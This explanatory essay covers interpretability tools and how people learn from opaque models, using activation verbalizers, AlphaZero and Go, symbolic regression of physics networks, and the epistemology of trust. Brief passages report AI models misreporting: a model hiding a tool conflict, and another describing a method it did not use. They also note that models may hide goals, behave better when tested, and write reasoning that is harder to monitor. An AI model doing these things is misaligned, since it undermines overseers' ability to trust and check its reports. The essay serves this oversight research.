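These results come from one small model and a small set of training texts. The Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were far more accurate, even though its reconstruction score was lower, at about 0.61. This is encouraging for Anthropic's NLAs, but it is also further evidence that the score doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

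The verbalizer is also as hard to understand as the model it describes, because it is a modified copy of that model, Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can trace a claim in a description back to a particular part of the activation, and that the verbalizer might infer things the activation doesn't contain. Under Suzuki and Wang's theorem, an explanation can be short if a long enough program interprets it. An NLA is an example, since its description takes under 500 tokens but turning it back into an activation takes a large part of a language model.

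One response is to use a simpler tool, such as the J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. It reads out the concepts in a layer with a single linear map, which only multiplies and adds. Such a map has much less capacity to add invented content, but it can't produce a sentence about how the concepts relate.

### How people can check an AI's explanation

People can use the verbalizer without understanding how it works, but they need a way to check its descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) evaluates each claim in a description separately, which makes sense when a description mixes true and false claims. Researchers have four main ways to check the claims.

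**Interventions.** Researchers can change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies, as they did in the rabbit and reward experiments. This is the most direct check because the result comes from the original model, not the NLA. But it can show that an activation affects a choice without showing what the activation is. Šekrst and Geld point out that the reward experiment would have had the same result if the activation held a belief, a copy of the instructions or just a tendency towards even numbers.

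**Predictions on new inputs.** A description that captures what drives a model should help people predict what the model will do when the prompt changes, but so far this hasn't happened. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This may be the most important negative result, since behavioural understanding consists of such predictions. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

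Researchers can train a secret into a model and see whether the explainer finds it, as in the auditing game and Taboo. They then know the right answer for certain. But a planted secret may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by itself, so success rates may not carry over to real models.

**Agreement between methods.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer in advance and was relying on it. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran.

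The best confirmation came from outside the network, in its training data. The Russian replies led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

Šekrst and Geld argue that checks are available mainly where they are least needed. Researchers can confirm an explanation of ordinary behaviour, but if a production model has a hidden goal, they have no known answer to check the explanation against. The Russian case is a partial exception, because nobody had planted the fault and the NLA helped people find it. But that case was unusually easy, since the replies were visibly wrong and the cause was in a database. If an NLA described a well-concealed plan, researchers might have no such evidence to look for.

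### A novel's worth of text for one answer

Even an NLA that never invented anything would produce a lot of text for people to read. At about 500 tokens per activation, describing every token of a 500-token answer at just one layer would take 250,000 tokens, or about 190,000 words. A person would need around 13 hours to read that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Other AI systems can search and summarise the descriptions, but then people have to trust those systems too.

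The descriptions may also reveal what a model has represented at one point without explaining the mechanism behind it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs can't currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model follows. In the rabbit example, the description suggests that Opus had planned a rhyme, and the intervention supports this, but neither explains how Opus found the rhyme or built a line that led up to it.

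NLAs do extend the range of questions that people can think to ask. An auditor with no idea why a model is misbehaving can read the descriptions, find a recurring theme and test it by other means. People can thereby learn some facts about opaque models that they would probably have missed.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes uses like this, after years of aiming mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is turning out to be tractable. The team also wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations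 directly. NLAs aren't ready to do this on their own. In May, Anthropic considered them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and its researchers tried to confirm NLA findings by other methods before fully trusting them.

Developers have often caught problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write out less of their reasoning, people will depend more on descriptions of activations and have less written reasoning to check them against.

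## AlphaZero's chess concepts: teaching people what a model has learned

People can also come to understand a model by learning its concepts, instead of having them translated into concepts they already know. Chess is a good place to test this because programs play far better than any person, and it is easy to check whether a player has found a program's move.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying any human games. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these to explore continuations and choose a move. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

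### How the researchers found candidate concepts

Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to a list of weights v, with one weight for each number in a layer's activations z. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position. They found the weights in three steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Such positions probably call for something that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
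2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and some lines that it rated as worse. They ignored pairs of lines with similar ratings.
3. They had a computer find weights that give the preferred line a higher score than the worse lines at every step, while keeping the total size of the weights as small as possible. This makes most of the weights zero.

Suppose a layer has only three neurons. After one move, the activations are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (3, 1, 1) in a worse one. After two moves, they are (1, 4, 2) and (2, 2, 2). The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 against 1 and then 4 against 2, so the second neuron alone separates the lines. When a plan works by preventing something, the preferred line has to score lower.

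AlphaZero's layers had up to 16,384 neurons. The researchers focused on two late layers where activations varied more across AlphaZero's games than across grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

### Teachable to a network, rare in human games

Many of the candidates described something people already know or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues used two filters.

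The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It learned much more from the concept's positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

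The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the main directions in which activations vary, once using AlphaZero's games and once using human games. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the better match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so only about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

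The novelty filter can show that a concept is rare in human games, but players may still know the idea and reject it as too risky. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage.

To illustrate each concept, the researchers looked for positions where the concept's score was higher at every step of AlphaZero's preferred line than at the corresponding step of a worse line. They used these positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

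### A bishop that takes two moves instead of one

In one puzzle, White has a bishop to develop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural choice that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero puts it on g5 and, if Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, retreats it to e3. The position is then the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that the pawn, which should shelter Black's king, has moved forward one square.

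The pawn's new position makes a queen sacrifice work. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six points together. Players normally sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, but here White goes on developing pieces. White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, and would be lost if the pawn weren't there.

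In a quite different puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn right in front of its own king to open up the board. Schut and colleagues say the concept seems to involve exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the placement of pieces, but that description would fit many good chess moves. They concede that it may not be clear what the two examples have in common. They also compared the concept with ones people have already named and found links to "space" and "recapture", though these only hint at what the concept is.

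The grandmaster missed both moves and at first solved none of the concept's four puzzles. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they solved two of four new puzzles.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

All four grandmasters hold or have held world championship titles. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because the new ideas might lie just beyond what these players could find alone, within what educators call the zone of proximal development.

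Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first tried four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines of play, but with no names or explanations of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or final test.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
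|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

(The paper prints the fourth player's second score as 7 of 15, but the gain of six percentage points that it reports matches 7 of 16.)

Every player improved, though the fourth did so by only one puzzle. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe it as statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If it measures how much the gains varied between concepts, eight rises, three ties and two falls imply that it should be at least 0.3. The gain might still be significant, but much less clearly.

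The lack of a comparison group of players is a more serious problem. The researchers compared networks trained on a concept with networks trained on random positions, but no grandmaster took the second set of puzzles after studying unrelated positions, or after no lesson at all. The players may simply have learned what kind of answer to expect. After a dozen puzzles in which the obvious move was usually wrong, anyone would start to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas. That is reasonable, but the first grandmaster still solved none of the first 12 puzzles.

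The final round was close to a test of forward simulation, because an answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players' gain is therefore in behavioural understanding. A player could find the move without understanding why AlphaZero played it, and the players' comments are the main evidence of whether they understood why.

The grandmasters described the ideas as "clever" and "something new", but also as very complicated. One called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". The most detailed comment was about the quiet queen move, which the player said stops a knight from advancing, protects a pawn and prepares the later pawn sacrifice. The player called this plan "not natural". These are good reasons for the move, but they don't explain what it has in common with the bishop puzzle. MIT Technology Review also found it difficult to judge how complete the players' understanding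 was, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026).

### Words for concepts that have none

A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts can't easily pass it on, because it has no name. Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like existing ones, because the words refer to existing ideas.

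Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models need new shared words. Some would name model concepts that people need to learn, and others would give models precise versions of human concepts. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they trained a language model to understand a new word that controls the length of its answers.

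The demonstration shows that a new word can help people instruct a model. Everybody already knows what a long answer is, so the demonstration doesn't show that a new word can teach people a concept they lack. Once people had learned a complicated pattern, a name would make it easier to remember, because they could treat it as a single chunk. But telling the grandmasters that a puzzle illustrated "concept 7" wouldn't have helped them without examples.

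### Go players after AlphaGo

The chess experiment involved four people, but a much larger natural experiment took place in Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and similar programs later became publicly available.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a program called KataGo to assess 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They scored each move as

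quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the score is 97.

The quality of play had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified each game's novel move, the first to make its sequence of moves differ from any on record. Novel moves improved by 1.11 points on average and all other moves by 0.60, so novel moves went from being 0.61 points worse than the others to only 0.09 points worse. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game. The gains per move are small, but they add up over the 30 moves a player makes in a game's first 60.

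Players could have achieved this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the remaining moves still improved.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, yet moves 21 to 50 improved too.
- Players also made better replies when an opponent had just departed from the program's best line, where a memorised sequence would be no use.

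The tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they can't measure how much of the improvement came from understanding. A player might have memorised another program's choice, or KataGo's second-best move. A new board position can also contain a corner pattern the player has memorised.

There is also evidence that players copy AI moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* notes a steep increase since 2017 in how often people choose the same moves as a program. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) analysed 749,190 moves and found the same tendency, with the greatest improvement early in the game, when uncertainty is highest. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI advanced knowledge of Go while reducing diversity. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding,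 because moves can differ from those in past games even if many players now make the same ones.

Access to a program seems to matter more than seeing its games. The essayist Henrik Karlsson points out that play began to improve about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around when an open-source program called Leela Zero came out. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) write in *Computers and chess masters* that Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

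With a program of their own, players can try any move in any position and see how the program would reply and how the move changes their chances of winning. They still have to work out the reasons for themselves. The grandmasters learned in much the same way, from AlphaZero's lines of play. The evidence therefore suggests that exploring a model's calculations teaches people more than watching its moves, but it doesn't cover explanations in words.

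### Who gained, and how much

Choi and colleagues found that younger Go players improved more than older ones, as did players in countries with more exposure to AI. Older players may have more habits to unlearn, but they may also have used the programs less.

Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found that their play improved steadily over four decades, with no significant effect so far from neural-network engines. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, has said that AlphaZero changed his style, but a change of style doesn't necessarily make a player stronger. Chess players had been learning from very strong conventional engines since the 1990s, so they may have had less left to learn than Go players did in 2016. The 21-point gain in the grandmaster experiment doesn't mean that learning AlphaZero's concepts would help players win more games.

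Even the Go players remain far behind the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no person has reached a rating above 3,900, while a later version of AlphaGo reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, that gap means the person would win about one game in 1,600. People have learned some of what makes the programs strong, but clearly not most of it.

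Both games are also unusually easy to teach in this way, because a program can supply endless practice positions with a good move for each. According to Newsroom America's summary, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues.

### The price of understanding in a 30-minute task

At work, people usually have to learn from an AI system while using it to finish a task. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals doing this at a large technology company. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using the same AI agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

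The data didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to construct a substitute. When working alone, the agent usually built the substitute from the same facts it then used for prediction. This is like labelling everyone who works late as "likely to leave" and then predicting who will leave from how late they work. The resulting model appears to be at least 90% accurate, but that figure doesn't show how well it predicts who will actually leave.

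Ma and colleagues graded each participant's work for completeness and validity. They also asked participants five questions about the work, such as which facts the model used and whether it contained this circularity. They used recordings to judge whether each session had ended mainly in human understanding or in a completed task.

| Outcome of the session | Sessions | Average completeness | Average validity |
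|---|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | 7 | 23% | 62% |
| Task completion | 12 | 74% | 52% |

People who did more of the work themselves understood more but finished less. The researchers found a similar pattern when they divided participants by their answers to the questions. The seven people with the highest understanding scores, a different group from the seven in the table, had completed 30% of the task on average, while the other 11 had completed 76%. Two more people had done too little for the researchers to score their understanding.

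Two designers handed in complete work but scored zero for understanding. One data scientist had a perfect understanding score but completed only 12.5% of the task. Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 had one with the circular flaw. None of the 11 noticed it, though four were experts in data analysis.

Experts understood more on average, scoring 51% to novices' 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero because they left the work to the agent, and knowing the field didn't help them. No novice scored above 60%, however much effort they put in. One designer spent the whole session asking the agent sensible questions, built almost nothing and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards.

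The study is small, and Ma and colleagues present it as a source of hypotheses. All the participants came from one company and chose how to use the agent, so people who worked more slowly may have differed in other ways. The scoring may also exaggerate the conflict, because people who hadn't yet built a model had fewer questions to answer, which could have made a high score easier to get. The difference in validity between people with high and low understanding scores wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that understanding led to better work.

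The time limit matters too. The company originally used the task to assess job applicants, who had several days and no AI. With that much time, participants might have both finished the task and understood it.

Half an hour is also very little time to learn something new. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that people need about seven chances to practise before they master a single piece of knowledge, and their participants said that new skills take days or weeks to learn. The grandmasters had only four worked examples of each concept, but they already had years of training. Schut and colleagues expect that less skilled players may need to be taught differently.

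## Planetary orbits: turning a trained network into an equation

The grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts from examples because nobody could put them into words. Physicists can state much of what they know in short formulas, and a computer can sometimes do the same with what a network has learned. *Symbolic regression* searches for a short formula that fits data or imitates a trained model. The program starts with random combinations of variables, constants and operations such as + and ÷. It keeps the best-fitting ones, alters and recombines them, and repeats this many times.

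The search soon becomes unmanageable because the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues tried it directly on a simulation of six bodies that attract one another. The resulting formula was a jumble of constants and coordinates that fitted the data badly. They got much better results by first training a neural network and then searching for a formula for one part of it.

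### A network with a separate part for forces

Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network, which treats every pair of bodies as linked. It predicts how each body accelerates in three steps:

1. For each pair, a small neural network takes in facts about both bodies, such as their masses and positions, and outputs a list of numbers called a message.
2. The program adds up the messages that each body receives.
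3. A second small network turns the total into the body's acceleration.

Physicists calculate motion in much the same way. They work out the force between each pair of bodies, add up the forces on each one and divide by its mass. But the training data contained only accelerations, so the messages could have been anything that led to good predictions.

Whether the messages turned out to be forces depended on their length. The researchers compared different lengths on four of the six kinds of force they had simulated, each in two and three dimensions, for a total of eight cases. Symbolic regression didn't recover the right law in any of them when the messages had 100 numbers, but recovered it in all eight when they had one number per dimension. A force has exactly that many components, so the network had no room to mix them with anything else. Both versions predicted about equally well, so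 nobody could have told from their accuracy which one contained a readable law.

Dividing the network into parts also makes the search much smaller. If a formula has two parts with a billion candidates each, searching for both together involves 10¹⁸ combinations, but searching for them separately involves only two billion candidates.

### Scoring the candidates

Symbolic regression produces a list of formulas, with the most accurate one found at each length. Length is roughly the number of variables, constants and operations. CORELS charges a fixed price for each rule, but Cranmer and colleagues instead chose the formula with the highest value of

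score = ln(error of the next shorter formula ÷ error of this formula) ÷ extra length

The table shows the longer candidate equations for one number in the message in a two-dimensional simulation of gravity, with scores calculated from the published errors. m₂ is the mass of the other body, Δx and Δy are its distances along the two axes, and r is its straight-line distance.

| Length | Formula | Error | Score |
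|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −7.32 Δy / r | 1,521 | 0.02 |
| 8 | −184 Δy / r² | 914 | 0.25 |
| 12 | −142 m₂Δy / r³ | 160 | **0.44** |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152 m₂Δy) / r³ | 131 | 0.10 |
| 16 | (31.6 Δx − 152 m₂Δy) / r³ | 69 | 0.32 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9 Δx − 154 m₂Δy) / r³ | 42 | 0.25 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9 m₂Δx − 154 m₂Δy) / r³ | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3 m₂Δx − 153 m₂Δy) / r³ | 18.0 | 0.01 |

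The formula of length 12 is selected because four extra symbols cut the error from 914 to 160. It describes an inverse-square force, since Δy/r gives only the direction, leaving 1/r². The first body's mass is missing because it cancels when force is converted to acceleration.

The shorter formula wins only narrowly. The formula of length 20 has about a ninth of the error, and a slightly different scoring rule would have chosen it. It is also more complete, because the network's message mixes the two directions and the shorter formula leaves one of them out. Both formulas have the right dependence on distance.

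### Newton's law from 30 years of orbits

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the solar system. They used NASA's positions and velocities for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained the network on the first 30 years and kept the last three to test it.

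The network learned the bodies' masses during training rather than being given them. Each body had one adjustable number for its mass, which was trained along with the network's weights, and the network divided the total force on the body by that number. The learned masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly pull on anything else, including Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from how its neighbours move.

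The researchers then took 500 examples of the forces that the network computed and searched for a formula using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The program tested over a hundred million candidates and scored them by the gain in accuracy for each increase in length. The winner was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement between the bodies and G is a constant. This is Newton's law of gravitation. A longer formula scored lower. When the researchers simulated the last three years with each of the leading candidates, Newton's formula also came closest to the true orbits.

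They replaced the part of the network that computed forces with the formula and refitted the masses, which reduced the average error to 1.6%. With these masses, the formula predicted the orbits as well as Newton's law does with the correct masses. The original network's orbits had drifted from the true ones within months.

Much of Newton's physics was in the network from the start. Lemos and colleagues built in his second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass, and his third, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. They acknowledge that the method wouldn't have worked without such assumptions. NASA's positions also come from fitting a model of gravity to observations, so they are less noisy than raw telescope data. The search found only how the force depends on mass and distance, though that is the central part of the law.

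*NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) recovered the inverse-square law from the orbits of 308 asteroids without starting from the final formula for their energy. On 31 asteroids not used in the fitting, the law worked almost exactly as well as a law refitted to each orbit.

Newton's formula is easy to understand mechanistically, but using it can take a lot of arithmetic. Simulating 31 bodies for three years in half-hour steps means calculating about 24 million pairwise forces.

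### A dark-matter formula that outperformed its network

Rediscovering a known law shows the method can work, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. Cranmer and colleagues also tried it on a problem with no known answer. Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos, and cosmologists want to use nearby halos to predict how dense the matter around a given halo is. The data came from a simulated universe with 215,854 halos.

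The network could send messages of 100 numbers, but after training with a penalty on message size it used only one. Symbolic regression turned the network into

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

where δ is the excess density compared with the average, M is the halo's mass, and the Cs are constants. The quantity e is a sum over neighbouring halos of

(C₄ + neighbour's mass) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance)^C₇)

The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula that scientists had designed by hand.

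The researchers then repeated the whole process without the densest fifth of the halos, where the density is more than twice the average. They got a formula of the same form and tested it on the halos they had left out.

| Average error | Halos used in training | Denser halos left out |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network was more accurate than the formula on familiar halos, but on the denser ones the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's barely rose. The two must often disagree on the denser halos, so the formula can't faithfully explain the network there and is more useful as a replacement. This was a single test on one simulation, so it doesn't show that formulas are always more accurate on unfamiliar data.

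The formula also reveals a pattern that would have been hard to see in the network's weights. Because the fitted value of C₇ is about 20, a neighbour's influence drops to almost nothing beyond a certain distance. In effect, the formula adds up the halos within a fixed radius, much as the hand-designed one did. Cranmer and colleagues found other differences between the two formulas less clear and left them for later study.

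### A transformer that predicted orbits but not forces

In these examples, researchers designed one part of the network to compute something like a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general-purpose network would discover Newton's law by itself. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of positions, each from a solar system with up to ten planets. It learned to predict the next position extremely well, with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming each planet stays where it is.

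Their test relies on how a model generalises from a few examples. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs only a little information to work out the forces along an orbit, and a network that uses the law should be able to do the same. The researchers therefore trained the transformer further on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system and had it predict the force at the rest, which it did poorly.

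They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated solar systems and applied symbolic regression to five samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, and all five were wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three didn't contain the distance.

A control experiment makes it unlikely that the search was at fault. The researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

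So accurate prediction does not imply that a network contains a compact law that it can apply to new problems. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are better evidence that no simple law fits the predictions. They are weak evidence for a different law per sample, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, and the best fit to messy predictions can easily change from sample to sample.

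Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force at ten of those times. Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training data, but most of their estimates of the missing forces were poor. However, the prompt didn't identify the ten force values as forces.

### Kepler's ellipses and the effect of the test

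Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the way Vafa and colleagues set up the transformer. The transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any other tokens. Even after training, it represented space only roughly, which made it poorly suited to calculating distances.

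Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks more robust. They then scored how well a weighted sum of a network's activations could reproduce various physical quantities, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Past positions the network could use | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

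With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it. This is closer to Kepler's description of the shape of planetary orbits than to Newton's explanation of it. An ellipse is also a compact law, so searching only for forces can miss other simple structures.

The short time step helps explain the result with two positions. Over such a step, the next position is roughly twice the current one minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force, so a network that sees only two positions can hardly predict well without computing that term. The two-position network was less accurate over long periods than the Keplerian network, which fitted ellipses, so developers who cared only about prediction would have chosen the Keplerian one.

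In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test's extra training on forces overwrote what the transformer had learned about physics. When they repeated the experiment, the extra training made the network discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. This would explain why distance was missing from three of the five formulas. When they left the network unchanged and trained only a weighted sum of its activations, they recovered the inverse-square relationship.

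Both replies show that a network can contain information about forces, but not necessarily that it uses that information. Researchers also had to know about forces before they could look for them. Liu and colleagues didn't extract a formula, and they say that extracting one automatically from a general-purpose network remains a challenge.

The replies weaken the claim that transformers can't learn Newton's law, but not the conclusion that good predictions are poor evidence that a model has learned a particular law. Similarly, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found that some systems that learn to control simple machines, such as a cart balancing a pole, did their task well even though their internal predictions of the machine's motion were inaccurate after a few steps. Across 30 tasks, one system's success did not correlate significantly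 with the accuracy of these predictions.

### When a short formula is within reach

This method works only if a short law exists, and not every environment has one. The network must also have a part that computes the law and little else, as the experiments with message length showed. Searching through all 109 million parameters of Vafa's transformer would have been hopeless.

The search also needs the right variables. Cranmer and Lemos both supplied the distance r. Otherwise, the program would have had to build r from the differences in three coordinates, and the same law would have been much longer. The data must also vary enough. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) gives the example of a planet on a perfectly circular orbit. Because its distance from the Sun never changes, an inverse-square force and the pull of a suitable spring produce exactly the same motion. Lemos and colleagues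 avoided this problem by using many bodies at very different distances.

Internò and colleagues had some success with more complicated systems. From a simulation of turbulent gas, they extracted a formula in which energy is 1.48 times pressure, close to the correct figure of 1.5. But for a simulated supernova, which the network predicted badly, the search produced a formula that didn't match the physics. The turbulence formula also describes only one quantity, not how the network predicts the whole flow.

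Language probably meets none of the conditions well. Predicting text depends on a vast number of separate facts and conventions, and nobody knows of a few variables that could play the role of mass and distance. Words also don't influence each other in independent pairs. In "not only cheap but good", the effect of "not" depends on "only" and on what follows, so adding up one message per pair of words would miss much of the meaning.

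Proteins are a harder case to judge. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The forces between its atoms follow compact laws, but the shape results from thousands of atoms acting on one another over a huge number of steps. As with the insect population, a short rule for each step doesn't guarantee a short formula for the outcome. A network that predicts the shape directly may also rely on similarities between related proteins, which come from evolutionary history and needn't follow any simple law. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa notes that people already use predictive models for protein folding, but says that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

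## What people can know from a model they cannot follow

Biologists rely on AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting the shapes of proteins, although nobody has extracted a formula like Newton's from it. The network has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and comparisons with data suggest that a high fraction of the predictions are very accurate. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it fair to say that this record justifies people in believing the network's next prediction, at least as an excellent approximation.

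If the prediction is right, a biologist who believes it knows *that* the protein has a certain shape. To know *why*, the biologist would also need to know what in the chain of amino acids produces that shape, and how the shape would change if the chain were different. Philosophers disagree about how much of either kind of knowledge an opaque model can provide.

### When a track record is enough

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. On this view, people can know that a prediction is true without understanding the model that made it. People trusted their eyes long before anyone understood the retina, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain.

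This seems right as long as the next case resembles the past ones. The pneumonia model would have failed if a hospital had used it to decide who needed extra care, because that care kept asthmatics safe. Rich Caruana and his colleagues found the fault in a model made of readable rules and concluded, according to Nautilus, that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too".

People also can't learn much about rare errors from a model's record. A model that makes 1,000 predictions without a mistake could still have an error rate of 0.3%, because a model with that rate would make no mistakes in 1,000 predictions about one time in 20. Over 200 million predictions, it would make about 600,000 mistakes. That may be acceptable if a laboratory checks the important predictions, but not if each mistake could kill someone.

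A model's test record can be misleading. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested that a language model may behave better when it recognises a test than it does in real use.

People have a similar problem when judging one another. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) points out that a person's past performance takes work to investigate, is only partly visible and may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. Two students can get the same exam score when only one has understood the subject. So we ask people to explain a principle or deal with an unusual case, and we can learn more from a few good answers than from a long record of routine successes.

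This shortcut is less reliable with language models. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but described another when asked. A child who can explain how to carry the 1 can probably add, but a language model may have learned the explanation separately from the skill. Test cases are still informative if they are new to the model.

### Humphreys and the steps that matter

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term *epistemic opacity* in his work on computer simulations. A process is epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps relevant to its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those steps. Some processes may be essentially opaque to every human.

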